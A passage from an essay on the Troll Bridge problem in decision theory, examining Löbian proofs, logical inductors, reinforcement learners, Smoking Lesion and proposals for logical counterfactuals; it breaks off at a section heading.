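Paul Christiano didn't believe the argument. In the comments he wrote that one has to be "super careful" about the phrase "sufficiently large" and about Löb's theorem. He suggested testing the argument on a market in which one trader starts with 90% of the wealth and is determined to make the agent cross.

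Both points bear on step 3. Prices in a logical inductor come from traders' bets, so they don't have to move to 1 as soon as a proof appears. If a rich trader can keep the price of a safe crossing high for some time after the prover has proved L(n), the agent may cross safely even though L(n) has a proof. PA then can't prove that L(n) is true if it has a proof, at least not with a threshold that covers the rounds in question, so Löb's theorem can't be applied.

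Demski answered that in a version of the algorithm whose probabilities jump to 1 when a proof appears, the rich trader would be out of the market immediately. He said he would be surprised if a version whose prices only rise quickly behaved much differently. But he could see how the distinction might block the proof, and he agreed that somebody should check it more thoroughly.

### What happens to the rich trader

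*Passing Troll Bridge*, a post from February 2018, works through Christiano's example. Staying yields 0.5, a safe crossing 1 and an explosion 0. The rich trader, called the enforcer, bets that crossing will succeed, and the bets count only if the agent crosses. The enforcer starts buying whenever the market's price for a successful crossing drops below 51 cents, and by 50.5 cents it is willing to spend all its money. As long as its money lasts, crossing looks slightly better than staying, so the agent crosses.

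The result depends on which version of the algorithm runs the market. The post concludes that the agent "probably converges to failure" if probabilities jump to 1 when a proof appears.

The standard algorithm has a loophole that seems to lead to the same result. It limits each trader's bets according to how much the trader could lose in any world that fits what the prover has proved so far. Once the prover has proved a sentence, it is true in all such worlds, so a trader can't lose by buying its shares and can buy any number of them. If L had a proof, some trader could bet enough on L to overwhelm the enforcer. The agent would then stay, which would make L true. So a proof of L would again imply L, as Löb's theorem requires.

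The post then changes the algorithm to also limit how many shares a trader can buy or sell at a time. Other traders can no longer use a proof of L to overwhelm the enforcer. They can keep betting against it only by selling shares for at most 51 cents, and each share pays 1 dollar unless the crossing was exploratory. They lose about 49 cents per share on nearly every crossing, so a rich enough enforcer should outlast them. The agent would keep crossing even if it found a proof of L. The step from □L to L therefore fails, so the Löbian argument doesn't produce such a proof.

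This result relies on a conjecture, similar to known results on gambler's ruin, that a player with unfavourable odds almost never catches up with a much richer opponent. The post expresses great confidence in the conjecture but doesn't prove it. The result also assumes that news of safe crossings reaches the market at least as fast as news of explosions. Otherwise, the enforcer could run out of money before its winnings were confirmed. Strictly speaking, the modified algorithm isn't a logical inductor, since a trader that places rapidly growing bets on proved sentences can exploit it. The post claims that it still has every good property that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for their algorithm, but calls the construction "horribly hacky".

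Nobody seems to have published a full proof or refutation of the 2019 claim. The claim is probably right for inductors that accept proofs immediately. It is plausible for standard inductors, but there it rests on an unchecked sketch and a loophole that "appears" to allow failure. If the analysis of the modified market is correct, the claim fails for some agents that resemble logical inductors. Demski's 2021 *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* accepts that an agent that reasons logically "with some looseness" can escape the proof.

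### Learners that do no logical reasoning

A typical reinforcement learner keeps an estimate of the reward for each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and updates the estimates from the rewards it receives. It needs no chicken rule, because it doesn't use proofs about what it will do. But it sometimes tries other actions to explore, so a troll can blow up the bridge whenever the learner crosses for that reason.

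Suppose the learner's estimate for staying is 0 and its estimate for crossing starts at −1. It then crosses only when exploring, and each time it does, the bridge explodes and its estimate for crossing falls towards −10. It never learns that an ordinary crossing is safe. If the estimate for crossing starts at +5 instead, and an early run of explosions doesn't push it below 0, the learner crosses from the start, usually gets +10, and keeps crossing. Occasional explosions during exploration have little effect on its choice.

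A theorem by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues helps explain why both habits can last. It applies to reinforcement learners that estimate the value of actions in *Newcomblike* environments, where outcomes can depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. Such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning that every action the policy chooses is the best available given that the agent has that policy. At the bridge, crossing is ratifiable because nearly all crossings by an agent with that policy are safe. Staying is also ratifiable, because an agent that normally stays crosses only when exploring, and those crossings all end in an explosion. The theorem therefore rules out neither policy, and which one the agent settles on depends on its starting estimates and early luck.

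Demski therefore doesn't count this as a real case of Troll Bridge. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes two tests for a real case. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its initial beliefs, and it must still be true in some sense that the agent could cross safely if it chose to. The reinforcement learner fails the first test because it crosses if its initial beliefs are optimistic enough.

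The learner is certain to fail if the troll also punishes any crossing that a record of successful crossings doesn't justify. No learner can then build that record, since every crossing before it exists ends in an explosion. This version fails the second test, because the bridge is impassable for every learner and staying off it is the right response. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski compares staying off to not putting your hand in a fire that burns you every time.

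## Is the refusal sound?

Calling the agent's refusal sound could mean that the proof of L is valid, that L is true, or that staying off the bridge is the right choice. Establishing one of these claims doesn't settle the others.

The proof is valid. With both assumptions discharged before Löb's theorem is applied, it uses only ordinary logic and facts that PA can check from two short programs. If PA is consistent, L is also true, but only because the agent never crosses, which makes the "if" part of L false. "If the agent crosses, it gets +10" is true for the same reason, so L's truth gives the agent no reason to avoid crossing.

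PA proves L but, if consistent, doesn't prove that crossing yields +10. A proof-based agent treats this difference as decisive, but Eisenstat thinks it shouldn't. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, he shows that the bad payoff provably follows from the risky action, but denies that it is "really" a consequence of taking it. Intuitively, if the agent took that action, PA would still be consistent and the agent would get the good payoff. He allows that we may not be confident of this and may want to give both payoffs some probability, but he finds it surprising that a way of judging actions should be certain of the less plausible one.

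### What the agent proves about itself

The agent proves "if I cross, I am insane", or C → □⊥, where "insane" is the debate's term for having an inconsistent logic. This is equivalent to "if I am sane, I stay". The agent doesn't prove that it is insane. A consistent agent also can't go on to conclude "I stay", because it has no proof that it is sane, which would be a proof of Con(PA).

An onlooker who sees the agent stay learns that PA is consistent, because PA proves that the agent stays if and only if PA is consistent. If the agent added "I stayed" to its axioms, its theory would be equivalent to PA+1, and it could prove that this troll will not harm other travellers. But it would learn this too late for the choice it has just made, and a troll that tests its new theory would present it with the same problem again.

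### The case for refusing

The best short argument for staying is still the commenter Gurkenglas's plain-English restatement of the traveller's reasoning: crossing would require a proof of my own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can have, so I had better not cross.

This is loose, because an agent that crosses would have proved only that *if* it crosses, it gets +10. But we can fill the gap using the agent's code.

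1. Suppose the agent crosses. Then PA proves that if the agent crosses, it gets +10. (The agent's other test for crossing never makes a difference.)
2. PA can check that proof and follow the agent's code, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
3. PA therefore proves that the utility is +10, with no "if" attached.
4. The troll's program gives +10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
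5. By Gödel's second theorem, which PA can itself prove, PA is inconsistent. The bridge blows up.

This is a complete proof of L, and it never assumes that L is provable. It still relies on self-reference, since Gödel's theorem is a special case of Löb's, but the self-reference is now confined to a general fact about PA that doesn't involve the agent or the bridge.

Another commenter on *Troll Bridge* argued that the agent is right about what sort of agent it is. Demski had complained that it seems absurd for the agent to be sure the bridge will collapse, and more absurd that its reason is, in a sense, just that it thinks so. The commenter answered that what the agent thinks depends on which theorems PA has, and that anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it crossing would have to conclude that PA is inconsistent. The commenter agreed that the outcome looks bad but wasn't convinced that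 the agent does anything wrong. An agent built to act only once it was sure of its own consistency would never act, because it could never have that certainty.

I think this defence works for the agent, but the agent's design is still open to criticism. Demski is criticising the theory that an agent should treat whatever it can prove about an action as that action's consequences. If an agent follows the theory perfectly and gets 0, while a program that crosses without any reasoning gets +10, that counts against the theory.

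### The charge of circularity

Demski accuses the agent of thinking an action is bad because the action indicates the agent's own insanity, "due to a troublingly circular argument". He objects to using L as a reason for a choice. He isn't claiming that the proof begs the question. No line of the proof assumes L, and Löb's theorem has itself been proven.

Demski argues that you can't call an action insane until you have worked out its consequences without presuming that you are insane. Otherwise your reasoning might be circular, with you avoiding the action only because it looks insane when it looks insane only because you avoid it. The agent that never takes the right-hand path, because only a damaged agent would, reasons in the same circular way. He admits that his principle wouldn't get any agent across the bridge. It implies only that an explosion is not a legitimate expectation of what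 would follow from crossing.

One reply was that the principle would also forbid harmless reasoning. The example was a bridge that is safe exactly when PA proves that it is safe. The statement that the bridge is safe is then Henkin's sentence again, equivalent to its own provability, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the bridge is safe, and it is. A traveller might think, "Suppose I cross. I must have proved that the bridge is safe, so it is safe, and I get 10." This seems reasonable, but it also starts from the act of crossing and infers something about the traveller's proofs. The answer in the thread was that the traveller can prove this bridge safe without mentioning their own actions, so the circular argument is unnecessary.

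The fact that a bridge is safe exactly when the traveller decides to cross doesn't settle whether they should cross, either. Someone who knows that a bridge is unsafe and that they won't cross it also knows that it is safe if and only if they cross, since both parts of that statement are false, but they are still right to stay off.

### The queen sacrifice

Demski's main illustration is a chess example in which the player's own bad moves take the place of the troll. A player believes that only poor players move their queen into danger. In the current position, doing so would force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that making this move would mean they are a poor player, who wouldn't manage to carry out the mate. So they expect to blunder afterward, and don't make the move.

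This is plainly a bad way to choose a move, but the error is harder to identify. The reply was that whether to hold back depends on what the player knows. If the player has only some evidence that the move forces mate, the rule of thumb that queen sacrifices usually fail is a fair reason to hold back. If the player can prove that the sacrifice fails, holding back is right even for an agent that demands proof. The commenter asked for a chess-like game in which such an agent proves that the sacrifice fails and does worse than some other agent as a result.

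Demski agreed that a rule of thumb can outweigh mere evidence, and that a player may conclude from it that the move is probably bad. But he objected to treating the imagined move as a sign that one is a bad player, and then marking the move down further for the blunders a bad player would go on to make. The player is imagining the move in order to evaluate it, so this makes the evaluation circular. Demski also offered a direct translation of Troll Bridge, in which the opponent can read the player's source code and defeats a certain strategy if the player chose it for a dumb reason. He guessed, probably correctly, that this wasn't what the commenter wanted.

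The commenter then argued that it is often sensible to infer one's skill from one's moves. A player whose skill varies from day to day shouldn't rely on playing well after a few dumb moves. The commenter saw no reason why the player shouldn't make this inference before moving, and be careful with moves that look especially good to bad players but are especially bad for them.

A more elaborate case makes the same point. Three subroutines with unknown weights vote on a chess player's moves. Timmy likes moving big pieces, Johnny likes good chess, and Spike tries to win while allowing for the other two. Moves A and B both start a gambit that Johnny could win 80% of the time if he played alone, but Timmy would ruin it. Move C would give Johnny a 75% chance of winning. Johnny votes for A and B. Timmy gives C a full vote, B a fifth of a vote and A nothing. Spike wants the gambit only if he and Johnny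 can outvote Timmy later, so he votes for A and against B.

Given these votes, B can beat A only if Timmy has a lot of weight compared with Spike. The commenter concludes that if B wins, the gambit will probably be ruined, even though Johnny rates B as highly as A. Spike's vote makes sense only because he considers what choosing B would reveal about who is in charge, and Demski had objected to this kind of update.

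In response, Demski conceded that expecting further dumb moves after a dumb-looking one makes perfect sense and is not an example of whatever mistake Troll Bridge contains. He also conceded that if Troll Bridge is as close to this case as he had been suggesting, the agent's reasoning makes sense too. But he still held that the inference is crazy if the *only* reason the move looks dumb is that dumb moves would follow it. In the player's case, a prior belief about queen sacrifices starts the reasoning. Without that belief, the first move is dumb only because it leads to a bad outcome, the outcome is bad because the later moves would be bad, and the later moves would be bad because the first move was dumb.

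Demski said he had no natural example of anyone reasoning like this. I don't think he needs one, because we can apply the narrower claim to the bridge by asking whether the agent has any reason to think crossing is dumb that doesn't depend on already having concluded that it is.

### Why the kind of agent matters

The proof-based agent does have such a reason. It crosses only if it has a proof, and the five-step argument uses this to derive the explosion without supposing that anyone has proved L. Demski could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent is closer to the sane case than the crazy one, because it can't know that crossing is safe and would never take the risk "unless we're being dumb". This is why he calls its refusal understandable and criticises only the reasoning behind it.

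The five-step argument fails at its first step for a probabilistic agent, which may cross because it judged the odds to be good, without having proved anything. The proof in the probabilistic case can rule out such a crossing only by supposing that PA has already proved L, which would force the agent's expectation for crossing down to −10. Only Löb's theorem then removes this supposition. The agent's case against crossing therefore depends on L being provable, and Demski calls this reasoning "absolutely circular".

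He adds two symptoms of the error. First, the agent is completely certain that crossing is dumb, when even an agent with some reason to suspect this shouldn't be completely certain. Second, the agent refuses to cross for any payoffs ranked in the same order as the original ones, even when the explosion would do almost no harm. Some of those payoffs ought to make crossing worth the risk.

Caution doesn't explain the refusal, because a cautious agent would cross once the danger became trivial, and these agents still refuse. One commenter argued that the proof-based agent is unreasonable only in preparing for the worst case, and that an agent using a logical inductor would cross if it wanted to get across badly enough and didn't much mind being blown up. Demski disagreed, because the probabilistic agent also refuses, even though it doesn't prepare for the worst case.

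L is also a true theorem about the probabilistic agent, so this agent too describes its own kind correctly, but that is a weaker defense of its refusal. A proof-based agent would have to become a different kind of agent before it could gamble. The probabilistic agent was designed to gamble when the odds are good, yet it turns down what looks like an excellent bet at this bridge. In this case I agree with Demski that staying is the wrong choice, even though the proof is valid and L is true.

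### What counts as a dumb reason

All this assumes that the troll is a fair test. In the story, it punishes anyone who crosses "for a dumb reason". In the formal versions, a dumb reason is an inconsistent logic for one agent, a crossing triggered by the chicken rule for another, and a random crossing for a third. When Armstrong pointed out that an agent might cross by default, Demski added default crossings to the list. Because the definition changes to fit the agent, the troll seems to punish whatever the agent happens to do.

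A commenter asked whether any definition of a bad reason makes EDT agents fail without making all other agents fail too. If "bad" just means irrational, or due to the chicken rule, the commenter thought a sensible EDT agent could cross. It would judge itself generally reasonable, expect to be fine, and stop thinking before it reached the Löbian proof. Demski replied that ordinary EDT has no such stopping rule, and that an agent that decides to stop *because* of the proof is already in trouble.

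Under the commenter's other definition, at the opposite extreme, a crossing is also bad if the agent expected a good outcome when PA proves that crossing yields −10. Take any agent that expects more than −10 from staying, however it estimates the outcomes of its actions. Suppose PA proves L and the agent crosses. Either the chicken rule made it cross, or it expected more than −10 from crossing, contrary to what PA proves. Both are bad reasons, so the bridge explodes. Hence □L implies L, and by Löb's theorem PA proves L for every such agent.

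We can simplify the troll further by letting it ignore what the agent expected. It now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA proves L. If PA proves L, any crossing ends in an explosion, which is what L states. So PA proves □L → L, and therefore proves L by Löb's theorem, whatever program the agent runs. This bridge is the reverse of the one that is safe exactly when it is provably safe. Even a program that crosses without thinking gets blown up, so the truth of L no longer depends on nobody crossing. Any agent is therefore right to refuse to cross this bridge.

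Demski objected that such a definition already assumes an answer to how actions should be evaluated. A troll that punishes people for expecting something other than what logically follows will punish anyone who thinks actions should be judged in some other way. The only surprise is that it also punishes agents that do follow the proofs. If his own preferred theory faced a troll like this, he would keep the theory and accept never crossing such bridges. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives the same answer to a troll that blows up anyone whose expectations about crossing differ from those of EDT. Since EDT doesn't cross, it is obvious that nobody should, so there is no longer a dilemma.

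Demski judges what counts as "dumb" one decision theory at a time, looking for a failing that the theory's own supporters would recognise, because he doesn't want a single definition that sorts all agents into good and bad. People who think that agents should choose by proof, for example, ought to agree that proving a contradiction is a bad sign. He also tried a general definition, on which a reason is bad if the action is bad by the agent's own way of evaluating consequences, but found it ambiguous for cases like the chicken rule.

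I think it is reasonable to tailor the troll in this way, because the purpose is to test theories. Demski uses outlandish examples, which he doesn't suggest are common, because they are simple enough to show exactly what a theory recommends. But each reason added to the troll's list removes a way of crossing safely, and once the list contains every reason, refusing is no longer a mistake.

### Could the agent have crossed?

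Demski's two tests of a genuine Troll Bridge are meant to keep the example between these extremes. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its prior, and there must be a way out that it could have taken. If the probabilistic agent stayed off only because it thought PA was quite likely to be inconsistent, nobody would call it insane, but it passes the first test because it refuses under every prior. With a troll that punishes every departure from proof, no agent can cross safely, so the example passes the first test but fails the second.

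The second test is hard to apply. Demski supports it with a strong intuition that in the original problem "the agent could just cross, and all would be well". But PA proves that if this agent crosses, the outcome is bad, so no model of PA contains a safe crossing by it, and an agent that trusts its proofs will conclude that it cannot cross safely.

One could try to make the test independent of the agent's opinion by asking whether some *other* program gets +10 from the same troll. In the original problem, a program that always crosses gets +10, and so does an agent that searches for proofs in PA+1. Even when the troll also punishes crossing by default, the PA+1 agent with four tests gets +10, since it never reaches its default. No program gets +10 from the troll that punishes every departure from proof. This test gives the answers Demski wants in all these cases.

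It is too generous in other cases, though. In an agent's "evil" problem, programs that act differently from the agent do well, but the agent itself has no way to do well. To tell Troll Bridge apart from such a problem, we have to say what would happen if *this* agent crossed with its program unchanged. If PA would still be consistent, the agent could have crossed safely and its refusal was a mistake. If PA would be inconsistent, the agent had no way to do well and the troll is unfair.

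Demski reports that supporters of proof-based choice have argued for the second answer. They say it makes perfect sense for the agent to think its action controls whether PA is consistent, so its reasoning isn't bad. Demski agrees that whether Troll Bridge counts against proof-based choice depends almost entirely on whether this belief is unreasonable, and he treats that question as open, even for his own examples.

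## Reasoning backwards from the action to its cause

The proof-based agent connects crossing with an inconsistent PA through the inference "I cross, so my proof search must have succeeded." Both proofs of L for this agent use it near the start. The inference is valid because the agent's code returns "cross" only after a successful search. But the search causes the action, so the inference goes from an effect back to its cause. The proofs then derive an inconsistency in PA from the successful search, and an explosion from the inconsistency.

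Eisenstat's 2015 version contains the same step, which he calls "causally backwards" in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. He takes it as further evidence that the bad payoff isn't a real consequence of the risky action. Reasoning from the action back to the search is a good way to learn what must be true if the agent acted, but it isn't what we mean when we ask what would happen if the agent were to act.

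### Cutting an action off from its causes

Eisenstat compares this with Bayesian networks, which are graphs whose nodes stand for uncertain facts and whose arrows run from causes to effects. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms. If we see the barometer fall, we reason back to the low pressure and forward to a storm. But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make a storm more likely. To represent the push, we delete the arrow from the air pressure to the barometer, set the new reading, and let the change spread only along the arrows that leave the barometer. This deletion is called an intervention, or graph surgery.

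Philosophers apply a similar rule to everyday counterfactuals. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, holds fixed whatever the "if" part doesn't causally influence. One of his examples is about jumping where there is no safety net. Even if you would jump only with a net, we work out what jumping would cause by assuming there isn't one.

At the bridge, the graph looks like this:

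```
PA's consistency → result of the proof search → action → payoff
PA's consistency → payoff
```

An agent that treats crossing as something it has observed reasons back along the top line to the conclusion that PA is inconsistent, so it expects −10. An agent that intervenes deletes the arrow from the search to the action, so its belief about PA's consistency doesn't change. It crosses if it has only slight doubt that PA is consistent. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* therefore lists "just be CDT" as an easy way to pass Troll Bridge. Demski uses "CDT" here for any decision theory with some notion of counterfactuals, physical or logical.

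Supplying that notion is the hard part. We can push a barometer needle without contradicting anything, but the agent's action is the output of a fixed program. If PA is consistent, "the agent crosses" is a false statement of arithmetic. Deleting the arrow means supposing that the program returned "cross" after its search failed, which its code rules out. The rest of arithmetic has to remain consistent with this supposition, since otherwise every statement would follow. Eisenstat concludes that we don't yet have a good analogue of graph surgery for logic.

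Implication can't provide the arrows, because it has no causal direction. PA proves both that crossing implies □⊥ and that □⊥ implies crossing. Causal counterfactuals normally obey an axiom called reversibility, which says that if supposing w gives y, and supposing y gives w, then y must hold without any supposition. If "supposing x gives y" means "PA proves x → y", Troll Bridge violates this axiom, because a sound PA derives crossing and □⊥ from each other but proves neither.

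### Smoking Lesion

Decision theorists have long argued about a similar inference. In the Smoking Lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that gives them cancer and also makes them inclined to smoke. Smokers therefore get cancer more often. EDT, as most people read it, advises against smoking because smoking would be bad news. CDT advises anyone who enjoys smoking to smoke, since abstaining doesn't remove a lesion. Demski sets out the parallel in *Troll Bridge*:

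| | Smoking Lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Possible internal fault | A lesion | An inconsistent logic |
| Action it leads to | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm it also leads to | Cancer | The troll blows up the bridge |
| Reason for holding back | Smoking is correlated with cancer | The agent proves that crossing ends in an explosion |
| Intuitive verdict | The agent should smoke | The agent should not expect an explosion |

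Demski concludes that proof-based choice is essentially a version of EDT. Both theories evaluate an action by adding it to what the agent knows, as if the agent had observed itself acting, and then inferring what the world is like. A mathematical connection between the theories supports his conclusion. If PA proves that an action leads to utility u, then every probability function that respects logic and gives the action nonzero probability also gives it an expected utility of u, conditional on the action being taken. Eisenstat has described proof-based choice as the special case of EDT that recommends an action only when all reasonable priors over logic would agree.

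EDT's supporters answer Smoking Lesion with the well-known "tickle defence". If the lesion works by causing an urge to smoke, a person who notices the urge already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more, so EDT permits smoking. Demski is unhappy with the usual set-up of Smoking Lesion and has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". He has defended EDT against such criticisms elsewhere, and says his defences also handle the chess player who won't sacrifice a queen, but not Troll Bridge.

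The tickle defence, at least, doesn't help the agent at the bridge. The counterpart of the smoker's urge is the result of the proof search. If PA is consistent, it never proves that an unlimited search has failed, so the agent can't take note of the result before it decides. Telling the agent the result wouldn't help either, because the result determines what the agent does, whereas a smoker who feels the urge can still abstain.

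### Does the agent control whether PA is consistent?

Demski objected that the agent reasons as if it could control PA's consistency. Gurkenglas asked what "control" means here, and gave the example of an agent that jumps off a roof exactly when it can falsely prove that jumping is wise. Gurkenglas thought this agent doesn't choose whether it is insane by choosing whether to jump, since the jump only requires an insanity that is already there. Demski replied that he wasn't treating implication as causation and that the agent needn't have any view on the matter. He was making the same complaint that CDT's supporters make about EDT, which is that EDT agents behave as if correlation were causation, even though EDT's supporters would reject that description. He added that he doesn't endorse this as an argument for CDT.

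Another commenter defended the agent by writing a speech in which it argues that it controls whether PA is consistent, as does everything else. If a rolling ball stopped and also kept rolling, PA would be inconsistent. We call that impossible only because it is contradictory, it says, and a reasoner who uses PA can't rule contradictions out. Likewise, if the agent's code implies that it won't take an action and it takes that action anyway, it makes PA inconsistent.

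Demski answered that an agent using PA *can* rule out the contradictory ball, because PA proves ¬(A ∧ ¬A) for every sentence A. The agent is sure that the world is consistent, even though it is unsure about PA. The commenter replied that if PA is the only logic you have, it is hard to see what separates an inconsistent PA from an inconsistent world. Later the commenter noted that PA proves each sentence ¬(A ∧ ¬A) but doesn't prove the sentence about code numbers that expresses its own consistency, which is the one the troll's rule uses.

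This undermines the analogy with the ball. The agent is trying to avoid a world in which some number codes a proof of a contradiction, not one in which crossing makes a sentence both true and false. No physical event makes a number code such a proof. Still, Demski doesn't find it absurd in principle that an agent could control PA's consistency by doing what PA proves it won't do. He objects to the certainty this belief produces and to the poor results of acting on it.

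Eisenstat considered a milder defence in 2015, that what would happen may depend on what the reasoner knows, and a reasoner confined to PA doesn't know that PA is consistent. The difficulty he saw was that this lack of knowledge should leave PA unable to prove anything definite about the result of the risky action. Yet PA proves that the result would be bad, as if the action changed PA's consistency through some mechanism.

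A commenter on Demski's post argued that the agent's conditionals are right for an observer, who should expect an explosion on seeing the agent start to cross, but wrong for the agent while it is deciding. When deciding, the agent should consider only the causal effects of crossing and ignore the other logical implications. PA's consistency controls what the agent does, but the action doesn't control PA's consistency. Demski agreed with all of this.

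The diagnosis seems right, but "causal effects" can't mean only physical effects. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box doesn't physically put money in it. The proof-based agent gets the million because the predictor ran the same program, so the prediction and the choice have the same source. An agent that ignored every logical implication would not get the million. The agent needs a graph in which its program's output is a node, with the prediction downstream and its own proof search upstream. *Decision theory*, a post about using Judea Pearl's causal graphs to work out what "would" happen, describes three plausible ways to set up an agent with such graphs. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which intervenes on the output of the agent's computation. To use it at the bridge, we would have to know which mathematical facts are upstream of that output.

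### Shorter proofs as a guide

Scott Garrabrant offered a partial answer at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in May 2015. He conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ. He meant this as a sufficient condition, not a definition. "Much shorter" could mean half as long, and "legitimate" meant consistent with shared intuitions about cases. For example, "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes" in Newcomb's problem, even for an agent that never takes both.

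The conjecture has some appeal for agents that play chicken. Such an agent can often prove a real consequence of an action from the world's code in a few lines, while the chicken rule keeps it from finding spurious proofs. Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false, but they kept failing to find a counterexample and began calling it the "Trolljecture".

Eisenstat's example refutes the conjecture. PA proves that the risky action yields 0 and doesn't prove the opposite conditional, so by the conjecture, 0 is the legitimate consequence. The conjecture also implies that PA would be inconsistent if the agent took that action. In this version the opposite conditional has no proof rather than a long one, but limiting the agent's search gives both conditionals proofs, and raising the limit makes the gap between their lengths arbitrarily large. The bad payoff has the short proof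 because reasoning from the action back to the search takes only one line. Proof length measures how easily a conclusion follows, regardless of the direction of causation.

Patrick LaVictoire revived the idea in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, after discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. For a set of axioms, let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ. He then gives φ the value

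v(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(φ) + d(¬φ)).

If φ has a proof of 100 symbols and ¬φ has one of 900, the formula assigns φ a value of 0.9. The formula is useful mainly when the axioms are inconsistent, because both φ and ¬φ then have proofs, and the lengths of those proofs still differ.

This lets LaVictoire add the fact that the original conjecture left out, that PA is consistent. He reasons from that fact and the premise that Eisenstat's agent takes the risky action. A payoff of 10 follows in a few lines from the world's code. The premises contradict each other, so a payoff of 0 also follows, but apparently only through a proof of Gödel's second theorem, which is much longer. The value of "the payoff is 10" is therefore close to 1, unless he missed a shorter proof. His general conjecture uses PA+n for a large n, so its premises already include PA's consistency. He intended the conjecture for judging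 an agent from outside and made no claim about an agent that would choose this way.

LaVictoire later added a notice that Eisenstat had found a counterexample to this version too. Eisenstat said there was nothing deep about it, since it is easy to write down statements that are hard to evaluate. A false sentence X whose shortest refutation is enormously long illustrates the problem. Suppose a program takes action a if X is true and action b otherwise, and action a gives a utility of 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false. If we assume the program takes action a, one backward step gives X, and therefore a utility of 10. Deriving a utility of 0 requires the enormous refutation. So 10 receives a value close to 1, although X is false and taking action a wouldn't make it true.

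One reader at first found this kind of answer reasonable, then noticed that inferring a mathematical fact from one's own action had made the first conjecture fail. But the reader didn't want to ban such inferences completely. Two different programs may check the same mathematical fact, and an agent that runs one of them can predict the other only by reasoning from its own action to that fact.

*Counterfactual Induction* builds proof length into a variant of the logical inductor, so that the market has prices for what happens in impossible worlds. Part of the motivation is that ordinary inductors learn to give false statements extremely low probabilities, which lets traders distort probabilities conditional on those statements very cheaply. The post's first definition of φ's value is the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from the premises together with φ, divided by the length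 of the shortest such proof from the premises alone. φ gets a low value if it makes a contradiction much quicker to reach. But if neither φ nor ¬φ shortens the proof, both get 1, when their values should add up to 1.

Repairing this leads to "valuations" that are no longer probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must occur, and every group of one, two or three of them has the value one half. The four groups of three have a total value of 2, but their probabilities add up to 3 under any probability distribution. A trader who bets on all four groups at these values therefore makes a certain profit of 1, so the market can't use this valuation for its prices. The post lists five conditions for a valuation but, as it acknowledges, doesn't show that the fifth is compatible with the other four.

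Even if the conditions are compatible, they define what happens in impossible worlds but do not address causes. According to Demski, Eisenstat's problem was invented to counter proof-length counterfactuals, which he regards as generalised chicken rules that lead to the same trouble. *Counterfactual Induction* gives no reason to expect its valuations to avoid this trouble.

### Arrows between mathematical facts

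One could also draw causal arrows directly between sentences of arithmetic. If PA's consistency comes before the agent's action, intervening on the action doesn't change whether PA is consistent, so the agent can cross. Eisenstat found this order intuitively sensible, but said that in general it is hard even to have an intuition about the order, let alone a definition.

The order might be subjective, with facts the agent already knows coming first and staying fixed. Eisenstat's counterexample is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The agent can see what the predictor put in the boxes, but it may still have to ask what they would have contained if it chose differently. To do so, it must vary something it already knows, so its knowledge can't determine the order.

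If the order is objective, there has to be a fact about which of any two mathematical statements comes first. Eisenstat considered it absurd that 417 × 596 = 248,532 should come before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. Difficulty is a poor measure of the order because of the hard-to-evaluate statements that refuted LaVictoire's conjecture, although easy statements that depend on little do seem to come "early". Another suggestion was to treat a proof of length k as an observation made at time k. Daniel Satanove pointed out that delaying every proof of a simple sum by one step would give an ordering that probably works just as well. An order of this kind depends on how a particular reasoner searches for proofs, so it isn't an objective order of mathematical statements.

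We can easily construct an ordering by putting the agent's action first and drawing an arrow from each sentence to all later ones. Eisenstat remarked that this works wherever proof-based choice works and fails on his example, because it places everything that provably follows from the action downstream of it. *Sketch Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals* considers a different graph, with the axioms at the top and an arrow from one sentence to another whenever the second can be inferred from the first. The post calls this model naive, and in Troll Bridge it has the drawback that equivalent sentences get arrows in both directions. Eisenstat knew of no proposal that both defined a causal network and handled some easy examples.

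### Accepting only proofs that run forwards

Gurkenglas suggested a more local approach that adds a "causation" ordering to logic, in which A implies B whenever A causes B. We would mark the causal direction only in the parts of a program that control an agent's behaviour. We could then say that the agent stays off the bridge because it is sane. An agent could also accept a proof about utility only if the proof never reasons from an effect to its cause, so that the action provably *causes* the utility.

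At the troll's bridge, such an agent rejects the proof of L. The proof can't be repaired by removing the backward step, because L doesn't follow from the troll's rule alone. A program that always crosses gets +10 if PA is consistent, so any proof of L must use the agent's reasons for crossing. The agent also has no forward proof that crossing yields +10, since that would require PA's consistency, so if it acts only on proofs, it still stays. But it no longer believes that the bridge would explode, and an agent that weighed probabilities could cross.

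The rule might exclude good reasoning, and a useful test of this is the bridge that is safe if and only if PA proves it safe. The rule rejects the argument that starts from the agent's own crossing, but the agent doesn't need that argument. A proof of safety makes this bridge safe, so the premise of the Löbian proof goes from cause to effect, and the agent accepts the proof and crosses.

The rule also gives a sensible answer when the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA proves L. Here a proof of L causes the explosion, so the argument from □L to L runs forwards, and the agent accepts L and is right not to cross. The direction of the premise therefore distinguishes a sensible refusal from a senseless one, even though both arguments finish with Löb's theorem.

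These tests assume that Löb's theorem counts as running forwards. Its proof uses a sentence equivalent to a claim about that sentence's own provability, and nobody has said which side of the equivalence comes first. The rule also conflicts with classical logic. "If the search finds no proof, the agent doesn't cross" runs forwards, from the search to the action. Its contrapositive, "if the agent crosses, the search found a proof", is the backward step. The two are classically equivalent, so any proof of one in PA yields a proof of the other. The proposal needs a conditional that doesn't imply its contrapositive, and rules for reasoning with it, but Gurkenglas gave only a sketch.

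### Changing the source code instead

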